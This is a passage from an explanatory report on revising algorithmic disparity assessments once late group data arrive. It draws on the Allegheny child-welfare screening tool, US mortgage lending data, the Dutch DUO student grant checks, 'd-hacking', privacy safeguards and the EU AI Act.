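6. Notify the people who relied on the first assessment.

Writing down the criteria first matters because people can call almost any change minor once they have seen it. Suppose a benefits agency investigates any disparity above 5 percentage points, and it reviews 16% of claims from group B and 10% from group A. The evaluator could decide in advance that the finding survives if group B's rate is still more than 5 points higher, disappears if the gap is 5 points or less in either direction, and reverses if group A's rate is more than 5 points higher. Because a disparity that survives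 can still grow or shrink, the evaluator could also commit to reporting any change of at least 1 point.

The old and new estimates come largely from the same people, so checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the result has changed. A better method is to draw many random samples of people from the data, calculate both disparities for each sample, and see how much the difference between them varies.

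Making one change at a time can reveal effects that would otherwise cancel. Suppose the agency's new file supplies missing group labels, and the evaluator has also noticed that the old code counted some claims twice. There are four possible runs, with these invented disparities:

| | Old code | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 6 points | 5 points |
| New data | 9 points | 7 points |

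The late labels raised the disparity by 3 points with the old code and by 2 with the corrected code. An evaluator who published only the first and last results would report a rise from 6 points to 7, and readers would underestimate the labels' effect. Removing duplicates alone lowered the disparity by 1 point, but the two changes together raised it by 1 point rather than 2, because some of the duplicates were among the newly labelled claims.

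Each further change doubles the number of runs, so four changes need 16. If that is too many, the most useful single run is the old code on the new data, since it isolates the effect of the new data.

The people to notify might include a regulator who closed a case, a department that set a budget, or researchers who used the figure. A notice attached to the original publication will also reach people who find the old result later. The notice should give the old and new figures and list any decisions the change affects.

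### Corrected records in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at the child welfare agency decide which reports about children to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. They concluded that the screeners had reduced the racial disparity that the tool alone would have produced.

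On April 19, 2022, county staff told the researchers that the agency used different data and rules for its own analyses. The variable that identified individual children in the researchers' file contained errors. The county also recommended a newer variable for identifying families with an open case. Screeners automatically accept new reports about these families, so the tool cannot affect the decision. The county sent a new file on April 27. Two days later, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published a full set of repeated results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and made their code public.

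| | First analysis | Repeat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in the data after the tool's launch | 51,750 | 35,697 | 31% fewer |
| Black and white children investigated, tool alone | 71.0% and 51.0% (20 points) | 67.9% and 50.0% (17.9 points) | Disparity survived, slightly smaller |
| Black and white children investigated, screeners using the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% (9 points) | 50.2% and 43.1% (7.1 points) | Disparity survived, slightly smaller |
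| Accurate decisions, tool alone and screeners using it | 51.0% and 46.5% | 48.4% and 50.4% | Reversed |
| Black children investigated, before and after launch | 52.5% and 61.8% | 50.5% and 50.2% | Rise disappeared |
| White children investigated, before and after launch | 41.2% and 52.8% | 42.7% and 43.1% | Rise disappeared |

The main finding held in the repeat analysis, where the screeners reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points, compared with 11 in the first analysis. The investigation rates changed much more. In the repeat, the rate for screeners using the tool was 11.6 points lower for Black children and 9.7 points lower for white children. Because most of this fall was common to both groups, the disparity changed by only 1.9 points. Errors in the two groups' rates cancelled in the same way in the study of late group labels.

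The comparison of accuracy was less robust. Accuracy here means the share of decisions that matched the outcomes the tool was built to predict. The tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners in the first analysis but 2 points less accurate in the repeat, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. They also doubt that the measure is fair to the screeners, who are not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. And an investigation can change what happens to a child, which makes any prediction hard to score. The *disparity* in accuracy barely changed, going from 13.5 to 13.6 points for the tool alone and from 5.4 to 5.8 for the screeners.

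A reader of only the first analysis might have concluded that the tool led the county to investigate about 10% more of the children reported to it, but the repeat showed no noticeable change. One plausible explanation is that the first file still contained reports about families with open cases, which would have inflated the later rates. But the researchers changed the population file, the variable identifying each child, the exclusion rules and the source of the race data all at once, so the published results don't show how much each change contributed. They could not have applied the new rules to the old file, which lacked the new variables. If the new file still contained the old variables, applying the old rules to it would have separated some of the causes.

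The main finding is more convincing because the county runs the tool that the paper criticised, and county staff chose the new data and recommended the new rules. If those choices had favoured the tool, the disparity might have vanished, but it fell by only about a tenth.

The repeat assessment is weaker on setting criteria in advance, since Stapleton and colleagues mention none. They describe the results that changed as less novel or important than the ones that held. That is fair for the rise in investigations, which they had left out of the original paper's highlights because other events might have caused it. It is less fair for the accuracy result, which the original paper had explicitly reported.

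### Mortgage lending and the missing credit scores

The researchers in Allegheny had the corrected data within weeks of the dispute, but a similar dispute in US mortgage lending has lasted more than 30 years. Lenders report their applications to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), and the public records show that they refuse Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. These records do not include credit scores, so lenders have argued that the gap reflects differences in credit risk.

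The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried to settle the question by asking lenders in its area for the missing information. Munnell, Tootell and colleagues published the results in 1996. Lenders had refused 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for 38 additional facts, including credit history, the gap was about 8 points. Critics disputed this result, partly because of errors in the collected records.

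The Markup revisited the subject in 2021 by analyzing more than 2 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans from 2019. In the raw figures, lenders refused about 16% of Black applicants and 6% of white applicants. After holding 17 factors constant, The Markup found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse a Black applicant than a similar white one. If the white applicant's chance of refusal were 6%, the gap would be about 5 percentage points. With newly published data, The Markup could account for applicants' debts and loan size relative to property value, but not for credit scores.

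The Mortgage Bankers Association objected to this omission. According to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*, the association said that credit scores and credit history are central to lending decisions, and that regulators do not treat gaps in HMDA data alone as evidence of unfair lending. In the version of its article that News 12 reposted, The Markup answered that trade groups had opposed collecting more detailed financial data, citing the risk that a leak could identify borrowers. It also said that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator with access to the scores, had found that accounting for them did not eliminate the disparities in 2019.

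Later studies with fuller data support part of each side's case. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022) reports that an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found smaller gaps after including the new risk factors, but Black and Hispanic applicants' refusal rates were still 2 to 3 percentage points higher. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, used the confidential records and found a remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, the same range as in the 2022 version of their study.

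Bhutta and colleagues then asked what might explain those last 1 or 2 points. Many lenders run applications through automated underwriting systems, which recommend approval or further review without knowing the applicant's race. Suppose lenders refuse Black applicants 2 points more often than white applicants with the same recorded scores, debts and loan sizes, and the systems also recommend approval for fewer of these Black applicants. The systems must then be using facts in the credit file that the researchers do not have. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of such facts and concluded that they explain at least part of the remaining gap.

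How much a missing fact could matter depends on two quantities:

error in the adjusted gap = effect of the missing fact on refusals × difference between the groups in how common it is,

where the second quantity compares applicants who are alike in everything recorded. If a past bankruptcy raises the chance of refusal by 20 points, and is 5 points more common among Black applicants than among otherwise similar white applicants, it adds 1 point to the gap. If it is equally common in both groups, it adds nothing.

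This formula helps in judging an argument in Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025). Cornerstone, a litigation consultancy, notes that even the confidential data leave out bankruptcies and how readily applicants answer a lender's questions. It adds that the statistical model of Bhutta and colleagues, fitted to 9 million applications, had an R-squared of 39.8%, so it left most of the variation in decisions unexplained. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single refusal, but a much weaker reason to doubt the average gap, because unexplained variation distorts the gap only if its causes differ between the groups.

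#### Does adjusting for credit history explain a disparity or hide it?

Even with perfect credit data, people would still disagree about how to use it. In the hypothetical example below, a lender treats applicants with the same score identically.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 800, of whom 5% refused | 500, of whom 5% refused |
| Low score | 200, of whom 30% refused | 500, of whom 30% refused |
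| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 17.5% |

The raw disparity is 7.5 points and the adjusted disparity is zero. A lender accused of treating Black applicants differently could fairly cite the adjusted figure.

But credit scores have causes too. National Mortgage News points out that people of colour have historically had less access to banks and to assets that build credit, and that credit assessments have not counted rent payments. Suppose 100 of the Black applicants with low scores have always paid their rent on time and would have high scores if rent counted. If the lender used those new scores, it would refuse 15% of Black applicants, and the raw disparity would fall to 5 points. So a third of the original disparity came from the way the score was built. The adjusted disparity is zero both before and after the change, so reporting only that figure would hide the score's effect.

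The adjusted gap is the better guide to whether a lender treats similar applicants alike, while the raw gap is the better guide to who is going without a loan. Someone repeating an old assessment should report both, and should not say that newly available credit scores correct the raw gap, which was never wrong. Press coverage can easily lose this distinction. *Fed study finds 'limited role' for racial bias in mortgage lending* (2022), in a bankers' association's ABA Banking Journal, accurately reported that biased decisions appeared less common than earlier research had suggested, but a reader could mistake that for a finding that Black and white applicants now have similar chances of getting a loan.

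Better data alone do not explain the fall in the adjusted gap from 8 points to 1 or 2. The Boston study covered one city in 1990, before automated underwriting was widespread, and the newer studies cover the whole country almost 30 years later. A regulator could test the effect of better data more cleanly by running The Markup's analysis twice on the same 2019 applications, first as published and then with credit scores added. It could publish both results without releasing anyone's score.

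### Late data on Dutch student grants

In the Netherlands, the missing data were the group labels. Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and the Education Executive Agency (DUO) checks whether those students actually live away from home. From 2012 to 2023, it gave each student a risk score based on three factors, with higher scores for younger students, vocational students and students registered close to their parents. Staff then worked down the list and chose which students inspectors would visit. According to the education ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), inspectors visited about 26,800 students at home and found misuse in roughly a third of cases.

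DUO did not record where students or their parents were born. The evidence of a disparity therefore built up in stages:

- In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. DUO soon switched to checking students at random.
- In January 2024, the consultancy PwC completed a study for the ministry that used students' neighbourhoods in place of their origins.
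- On March 1, 2024, the minister sent parliament PwC's study and a report by Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation working for DUO. The minister concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated, and apologised.
- On May 6, 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students.
- On May 22, 2024, the minister sent parliament Algorithm Audit's analysis of those figures.

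PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) compared students in neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with students elsewhere. It found that the risk score usually differentiated little between the two groups, and that the disparity arose mainly when staff chose whom to visit. PwC called bias plausible but said the available data did not allow more certainty. The first report, Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), could not test for bias by migration background and said the data had not yet arrived.

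Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) then ran the test that had been missing. It compared students who were born outside Europe, or had a parent born there, with students of Dutch origin. The main results are for 2014, when 248,650 students received the grant.

| Stage | PwC, by neighbourhood | Algorithm Audit, by origin, 2014 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Little difference in most years | Non-European group 2.0 times as likely to be rated high-risk | Conclusion changed for 2014 |
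| Staff selection | Clear disparity | Non-European group 6.2 times as likely to be selected | Survived, apparently larger |
| Result of the visit | Difference in 2014 and 2017, but not in most years | Non-European group made up 63.2% of those selected and 86.3% of those found to have misused the grant | Survived for 2014 |

DUO selected about 3.2% of the non-European group and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. The non-European group was also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

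Comparing neighbourhoods can hide much of a disparity like this. Suppose half of the students in high-migration neighbourhoods have a non-European background, compared with 15% elsewhere, and that DUO selects 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of all others, wherever they live. The selection rate is then about 1.9% in high-migration neighbourhoods and 0.9% elsewhere. The ratio between neighbourhoods is about 2, while the ratio between the two groups of students is more than 6.

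This may explain much of the difference between the studies, but how much is unknown. In its letter of May 22, 2024, the ministry warned that the results were not directly comparable because the methods differed. PwC covered seven years and counted anyone with a parent born abroad as having a migration background, whereas Algorithm Audit mostly used one date in 2014 and separated European from non-European origins. Someone could isolate the effect of the new labels by repeating PwC's calculation for the students of February 2014, then replacing only the neighbourhoods with students' origins.

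The disparity in the risk score depends on the year. In 2019, the non-European group was 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk, although staff were 3.6 times as likely to select them. By then, most recipients were vocational students, because the government had stopped giving the grant to new university students in 2015. Many students born outside Europe also had no risk rating, because DUO did not know where their parents lived. Among students with a rating, Algorithm Audit found that the profile assigned more risk to the non-European group in both years. Whether the 2019 score looks biased therefore depends partly on how the analyst counts students without a rating.

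The late data also helped explain how the disparity arose. The first report had found that students registered very near their parents got more visits than their risk scores implied, and it recommended checking whether these students tended to have a migration background. They did. In 2014, more than 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents, but at a different address, had a non-European background, compared with 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away.

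Unlike the screeners in Allegheny, staff did not correct for this. Among students the score rated as high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Students with a non-European background also got more visits when rated low-risk, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual prejudice was responsible. Staff had instructions to skip student houses, for example, where students without a migration background are more likely to live, according to PwC. The minister accepted in answers to parliament that human involvement had made the bias worse (*Vragen van het lid Soepboer*, Soepboer and Dijkgraaf, 2024).

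The new data could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often, because DUO found misuse mostly among the students it checked, and it checked these students far more. Random checks would avoid this problem, but DUO's two random samples, from 2014 and 2017, contained 680 students and about 25 cases of misuse, too few to compare groups.

#### What DUO kept and what it lost

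PwC could not recover some of the analyses behind the risk profile because the period for archiving them had expired. These would have been among the most useful for repeating the assessment. PwC also found that nobody could reproduce the way staff had selected students for visits. Government auditors found that DUO had not deleted or anonymised any personal data from the checks since 2011, in breach of privacy law. An institution can avoid both problems by archiving its code, decision rules and summary tables separately from personal records. Statistics Netherlands supplied its figures as totals for groups of more than ten students, and Algorithm Audit published them with its code, so other people can check the results without seeing anyone's file.

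The ministry informed parliament about two weeks after the data arrived, which is fast, but its letter seems to contain a wrong figure. The letter gives 86% as the share of students with a non-European background among those who filed objections. Algorithm Audit found that this share was between 79% and 85%, depending on the year, and that 86.3% was the share among students found to have misused the grant in 2014. A table of old and new results in the letter might have prevented the confusion.

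The findings had serious consequences for students. According to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, a Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from an indirectly discriminatory control process is invalid. The next month, the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

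In the Dutch case, the government also acted before the missing data arrived. DUO stopped its risk-based checks within weeks of the first news reports, and the minister apologised two months before Statistics Netherlands supplied the students' origins. Stopping was sensible despite the incomplete evidence, because DUO could resume the checks if the later data showed they were fair, while students could not undo an unwarranted home visit. A decision that is hard to reverse, such as paying compensation, needs firmer evidence, and here the decision to compensate came after the new figures.

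### Choosing the result you want

A critic could object that every repeat gives researchers another chance to find the answer they prefer, because they can choose among exclusion rules, group definitions and versions of the data, and then publish the combination that produces it.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) describe a closely related problem that they call "d-hacking", short for discrimination-hacking. It means searching through many models and choosing one that looks fair on a particular sample but may not be fair in use. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Both can happen without any intent to deceive.

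They demonstrated the problem with mortgage records from Boston. They trained four types of model to approve men and women at equal rates, and repeated this for ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a disparity of 20 points, while the other three models averaged 9 to 11. But on one split, logistic regression had a disparity of only 6.7 points, and the other models ranged from 8.4 to 12.8. A company that reported only this split could present its worst model as its fairest. Similarly, on a dataset of German loans, the least fair model averaged a disparity of 9.2 points, but had only 0.8 on its best split.

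A second experiment is closer to moving a system to a new population. The researchers trained and tested models on applications from the county that contains Boston, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. In the new area, the disparity of the model that had looked fairest rose from 1.0 to 5.9 points, and another model's rose from 8.7 to 30.6.

These experiments concern the choice of a model, but the choice of an analysis creates the same opportunity. Suppose an evaluator can choose among three data vintages, two definitions of the groups, two exclusion rules and two treatments of people without labels, which gives 24 possible results. If the true disparity is 5 points and each result varies around it independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of the 24 will be about 2 points on average. Real results would vary less because they share most of their data, but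 the lowest would still be too low.

Many of the choices are also reasonable, so an outsider may not notice anything wrong. One example is the treatment of the unrated Dutch students. Another is the choice of which loans to include in mortgage research. In *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, Ky and Lim (2022) kept only conventional 30-year home-purchase loans, which makes the applications easier to compare but leaves out other kinds of borrowers.

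Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that developers document every analysis they run and register their fairness tests in advance. For a repeat assessment, a registered plan should state:

- the population, the dates and the exclusion rules;
- how the evaluator will define the groups and treat people without labels;
- the measure of disparity, and the result that would change the conclusion;
- which of the original findings the evaluator will recalculate, so that nobody can repeat only the unwelcome ones.

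A plan like this has limits. The evaluator has already seen the first result and can guess which rules would change it. The new data may also contain something nobody anticipated, like the variable for open cases in Allegheny. The evaluator should be free to use it, but should publish the planned analysis next to the improved one and explain the difference. A plan can also commit the evaluator to a bad rule, such as dropping everyone without a label, and following that rule would repeat the original error.

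If a result still depends on a disputed choice, the evaluator can run every reasonable version of the analysis and report the full range of results. This makes it much harder to hide an inconvenient result, although people can still argue about which versions are reasonable.

The critic's objection also applies to keeping an old assessment. The original analysis used one vintage and one set of rules, and an institution that likes the result can protect it by never repeating the calculation. Black, Gillis and Hall note that US discrimination law has traditionally required people who allege a disparity to show that it is not due to chance or to how they measured it. They argue that companies claiming their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny. The same standard would suit repeat assessments, so someone who wants to keep relying on an old finding of no disparity should have to show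 that it holds on the newer data.

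## Collecting group data sooner and scheduling repeat assessments

Institutions can get missing labels sooner by changing how they collect them, and they can plan repeat assessments before anyone disputes the first result. Collecting more labels also creates risks for the people who provide them, and some critics think fairness researchers have underestimated those risks. The main EU and US rules call for some repeated measurement, but none requires an institution to revise an old disparity finding when missing data arrive.

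### What product teams did about data

For their 2019 study, Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine-learning products. Most interviewees said their teams looked to the data before the model when trying to make a product fairer. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their teams had some control over data collection, and 58% of those considered fairness when collecting data. Only 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of those, 73% (about 40 people) said their teams had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

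An engineer working on automated essay scoring said the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score that group fairly, but such essays were very rare in the team's data. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from.

The teams had less control over group labels than over training data. Many could get demographic data only for whole schools or regions, if at all. One interviewee pointed out that a school's demographics can mislead if only its gifted or remedial students use the product. Another team built a tool to guess sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, then decided not to use it. Of the respondents asked, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful.

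The study probably overstates the industry's interest in fairness, because Holstein and colleagues recruited people through contacts and sought out teams whose products had received press coverage about bias. Even so, 36% of survey respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all.

Later work suggests that group labels are still scarce. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, report that most companies' legal and policy teams advise against collecting sensitive data unless the law requires it, partly because a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it may become liable. In 2026, Black, Bogen and colleagues found that many US lenders still hesitated to ask applicants for their race. These studies cover different industries, so they cannot show whether the teams interviewed in 2019 have changed their practice.

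### Four ways to get labels sooner

Because imputation did not reliably correct their disparity estimates, Gosciak and colleagues recommend reducing delays in collecting group data. An institution can do this in four main ways.

An organization can ask everyone for their group data at intake and check at the next visit that the answer was recorded. The wording and setting of the question matter. Gosciak and colleagues cite research that found trade-offs between asking aloud, on paper and on a tablet. They also cite an Urban Institute report that attributes poor data partly to distrust and to institutions asking people the same question several times with different categories. Better intake would still leave some delays, since incomplete registration visits explained only part of the delay in the primary-care records.

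An institution can get group data sooner by improving its record systems. Sometimes a label already exists but has not reached the evaluator, so nobody needs to ask the patient again. The US arthritis registry, for example, recovered most of its missing labels, mainly from health records. A clinic could connect its registration software to its health records, or send updates as they happen instead of extracting them periodically. The evidence that better software shortens delays is correlational, so an institution should try a change in a few clinics before paying for it everywhere.

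An organization can link its records to insurance or official data. Gosciak and colleagues suggest insurance data because insurers may have higher reporting standards. Linking can supply group labels for people who never return, but it leaves out people without a match and introduces conflicting answers, as happened when the primary-care registry was linked to Census responses.

Finally, it can follow up a random sample of people who have no label. Suppose a network of clinics uses a model to decide which of 10,000 patients with diabetes to invite to a support programme. Just after the first quarter of 2027, its records look like this:

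| | Group A | Group B | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,400 | 2,500 | 4,100 |
| Received an invitation | 1,020 (30%) | 650 (26%) | 1,390 (34%) |

The labelled patients show a disparity of 4 percentage points. Staff then phone a random quarter of the unlabelled patients, 1,025 people. They find 650 members of group A, 240 of them with invitations, and 371 members of group B, 107 of them with invitations. The other four do not answer. Each person reached represents four unlabelled patients, so the estimated rates are

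group A: (1,020 + 4 × 240) ÷ (3,400 + 4 × 650) = 33.0%

group B: (650 + 4 × 107) ÷ (2,500 + 4 × 371) = 27.1%

The disparity is now 5.9 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points because staff phoned only a sample. If they had phoned one patient in ten, the margin would have been about 3.5 points. The calls replace an error of unknown size and direction with one that the evaluator can calculate. This works only if nearly everyone answers, because if half the sample refused, the evaluator would again have to guess how people without labels differ from the rest.

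### The case against collecting more

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting more demographic data does not always fix unfairness and can harm the marginalised people it is supposed to help. They do not claim that institutions should never use such data.

Group labels can be used to discriminate directly against people, which is hard to prove in individual cases. Government agencies also increasingly request companies' data, and a person's country of birth and language can help agencies infer immigration status even if the company never recorded it. People may respond by withholding information. For example, many users of the dating app Grindr stopped sharing their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms.

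Misclassification is another problem. A person may identify with one race, tick a different one on an official form, and appear to strangers to belong to a third. Someone who discriminates based on appearance responds to the third, so an assessment that uses the form can miss the discrimination. Putting people in a category that doesn't fit them can also cause distress.

Andrus and Villeneuve also connect fairness data to surveillance. Institutions have often subjected disadvantaged communities to invasive data collection in the name of better services, and fairness gives them one more justification. The data may then be used for purposes nobody agreed to. The US government developed a tool called PATTERN to predict reoffending and guide prisoners' rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during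 the pandemic.

They also object to fixed categories. Many datasets record only two genders, or combine Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, which hides disadvantaged subgroups. Some people's identities change over time or depend on context. The company that holds the labels also usually decides what counts as fair. It can adjust a system to meet that definition without improving anyone's experience, or draw attention away from whether it should use the system at all.

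These objections support different policies. Exposure and surveillance are reasons to keep fewer labels for less time, which conflicts with repeating an assessment years later. Misclassification is a reason to ask people for their group instead of inferring it, and Andrus and Villeneuve count inference among the riskiest methods for both accuracy and privacy. A lender therefore gains little by estimating race from surnames instead of asking. Collecting no group data also causes harm. Andrus and Villeneuve note that many US state and local agencies left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were.

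Changing identities are a particular problem for repeat assessments. Andrus and Villeneuve want people to be able to update their labels, but if an evaluator replaces old answers with new ones, a revised disparity will combine the effects of late labels and changed ones. The evaluator can separate these effects by keeping every answer with its date and running the assessment twice, first with each person's earliest answer, even if it arrived late, and then with their latest.

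### Safeguards and their limits

Some safeguards let an institution calculate a disparity without learning anyone's group. Secure multiparty computation, for example, keeps the labels encrypted while computers do the arithmetic. In a simple version, software records group B as 1 and group A as 0. It splits each person's number into two parts that add up to it, such as 738 and −737 for a 1, and sends one part to the company and the other to an outside organisation. Each adds up its parts for everyone the company selected. When they combine the two totals, they learn how many of those people belong to group B, but not which ones. The software can add parts for late labels at any time. The protection fails if the two organisations share their individual parts.

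Other methods protect the data or results that an institution releases. To achieve k-anonymity, an analyst removes or merges details until nobody has a unique combination of facts. Differential privacy adds enough random noise that the results barely depend on any one person's data. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that such methods introduce errors that can lead to misleading conclusions.

Publishing repeated revisions creates another privacy risk. If a clinic reports 40 labelled patients from group B in April and 41 in May, anyone who knows whose label was added can infer that person's group. Releasing late labels in yearly batches makes this inference harder, as does leaving out small groups. Gosciak and colleagues, for example, published totals only for groups of more than ten.

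Encryption does not give people any say over the categories or how an institution uses their answers. To give them that say, Andrus and Villeneuve favour data cooperatives, whose members pool and govern their data together, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages it for them. Some Indigenous peoples already run their own data collection and have rejected outsiders' rules that define membership by degree of ancestry. Andrus and Villeneuve also want institutions to tell people how they used the data and ask whether they still agree. A dated revision would be a good time to do this, although every withdrawal would leave less data for the next estimate.

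They acknowledge that these arrangements leave problems unsolved. Payments might attract mostly disadvantaged people. Data from volunteers can also expose people who never volunteered, as when US immigration authorities used purchased phone-location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. And companies have little reason to work with a trust unless the law or public pressure pushes them to.

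### An early estimate or a late one

Waiting for more labels can prolong a disparity, because the institution keeps making decisions in the meantime. In the clinic network, about 4,000 of the 10,000 patients turn out to belong to group B, and the final disparity is 6 points. If nothing changes, group B will receive about 240 fewer invitations every quarter than it would at group A's rate. But an institution that acts too early may correct a disparity that doesn't exist, or favour the group that was already ahead.

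Whether to act on a first estimate or wait for late labels depends on how far those labels could move the result, how close the result is to the level that would prompt action, and how easily the institution could undo that action. Past revisions are the best guide to how far a result could move. If late labels have never changed the network's disparity by more than 2 points and the threshold for a review is 3, a first estimate of 10 points justifies a review, but an estimate of 4 does not, because late labels could bring it down to 2.

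The effect of late labels varied so much from year to year in the primary-care records that the range of past revisions is a safer guide to future ones than their average. Even the range is unreliable after staff change how they collect labels.

### A schedule for repeat assessments

The US mortgage records, which regulators publish in three dated versions, provide a model. A disparity assessment could follow a similar calendar:

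1. Before the period begins, the institution writes down the population, the groups, the measure, the release dates and the disparity that would prompt action.
2. Soon after the period ends, it publishes a provisional estimate. This states what share of people have labels, the selection rate among those who don't, and how far earlier provisional estimates moved.
3. It publishes dated revisions after one year and three years, changing only the data, and keeps every earlier version available.
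4. It calls an estimate final only when hardly any new labels are arriving, and states how many people still have none.

Some events should prompt an unscheduled repeat:

- The developer updates the model, or the institution changes its cut-off.
- The institution changes its intake form, record software or group categories.
- A batch of late labels raises the labelled share by more than, say, 5 points between releases.
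- Someone finds an error in the data or code.
- Someone is about to rely on the figure for a decision that is hard to reverse.

Suppose the clinic network cannot afford the phone calls and relies on labels as they arrive. The first and last labelled shares below match those in the primary-care study by Gosciak and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Release | Patients with labels | Group A | Group B | Disparity | Range allowing for past revisions |
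|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027, provisional | 59% | 30% | 26% | 4 points | 2 to 6 points |
| April 2028, revised | 85% | 32% | 27% | 5 points | 4 to 6 points |
| April 2030, final | 99.85% | 33% | 27% | 6 points | None |

The network has promised to review the model if the disparity exceeds 3 points. In April 2027, the range spans that threshold, so the result is unsettled. A year later, the whole range is above 3 points, and the review can start two years before the final figure is available. The phone calls would have let the review start another year earlier, because the whole range of their estimate, 5.9 points give or take 2, was already above the threshold.

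Suppose the developer supplies a new model in October 2027. This does not change the figures for early 2027, but the new model needs its own assessment. In January 2028, the network publishes a provisional disparity of 3 points for the new model. The fair comparison is with the old model's provisional figure of 4 points, which shows an improvement of 1 point. A manager who waited until April and compared the new model's provisional figure with the old model's revised figure of 5 points would see an improvement of 2 points.

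These revisions cover the same decisions with fuller records, so they cannot show whether the invitations helped anyone. To find out, the network would have to follow the same patients and measure, for example, their blood sugar and hospital admissions after one and two years. It could publish those results on the same dates but in a separate table, so readers don't mistake a change in patients' health for a correction to the records.

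### What the law requires

| Rule | Requires following effects over time? | Requires revising past findings? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: monitoring of high-risk systems | Partly: the system's performance, but not its later effects on people | No |
| EU AI Act: sensitive data for bias detection | No: a permission with conditions | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No: a new audit each year | No |
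| US Medicaid: quality measures by race | Partly: repeated figures for each group | No |
| California: hospital equity reports | Partly: yearly figures and an action plan | No |

#### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. The main monitoring duty, set out in *Article 72* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies with the Act. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this matters especially for systems that keep learning after release. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to monitor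 its operation and inform the provider where relevant.

These duties require more than a single assessment, but they concern the system rather than what happens to people afterwards. A hiring tool could perform equally well for two groups every year while rejected applicants from one group gradually stopped applying. Article 15 of the Act comes closest to the long-term argument. It requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

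Most of this has yet to take practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, 2026, postponed the main high-risk requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a lack of technical standards. According to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. The postponement covers the requirements that providers must check their systems against, but not Article 72 itself.

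The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could keep using a hiring tool released in November 2027 without the tool ever having to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption covers many of the systems that have been in use longest and have had the most time to affect people.

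The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans. By September 2, 2027, it must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. That guidance could recommend provisional estimates and dated revisions, although the regulation does not require it to.

#### Sensitive data for bias detection

EU law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. They may process the data only where strictly necessary to address biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations"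 (a feedback loop). The article also states that it does not oblige these organisations to look for bias.

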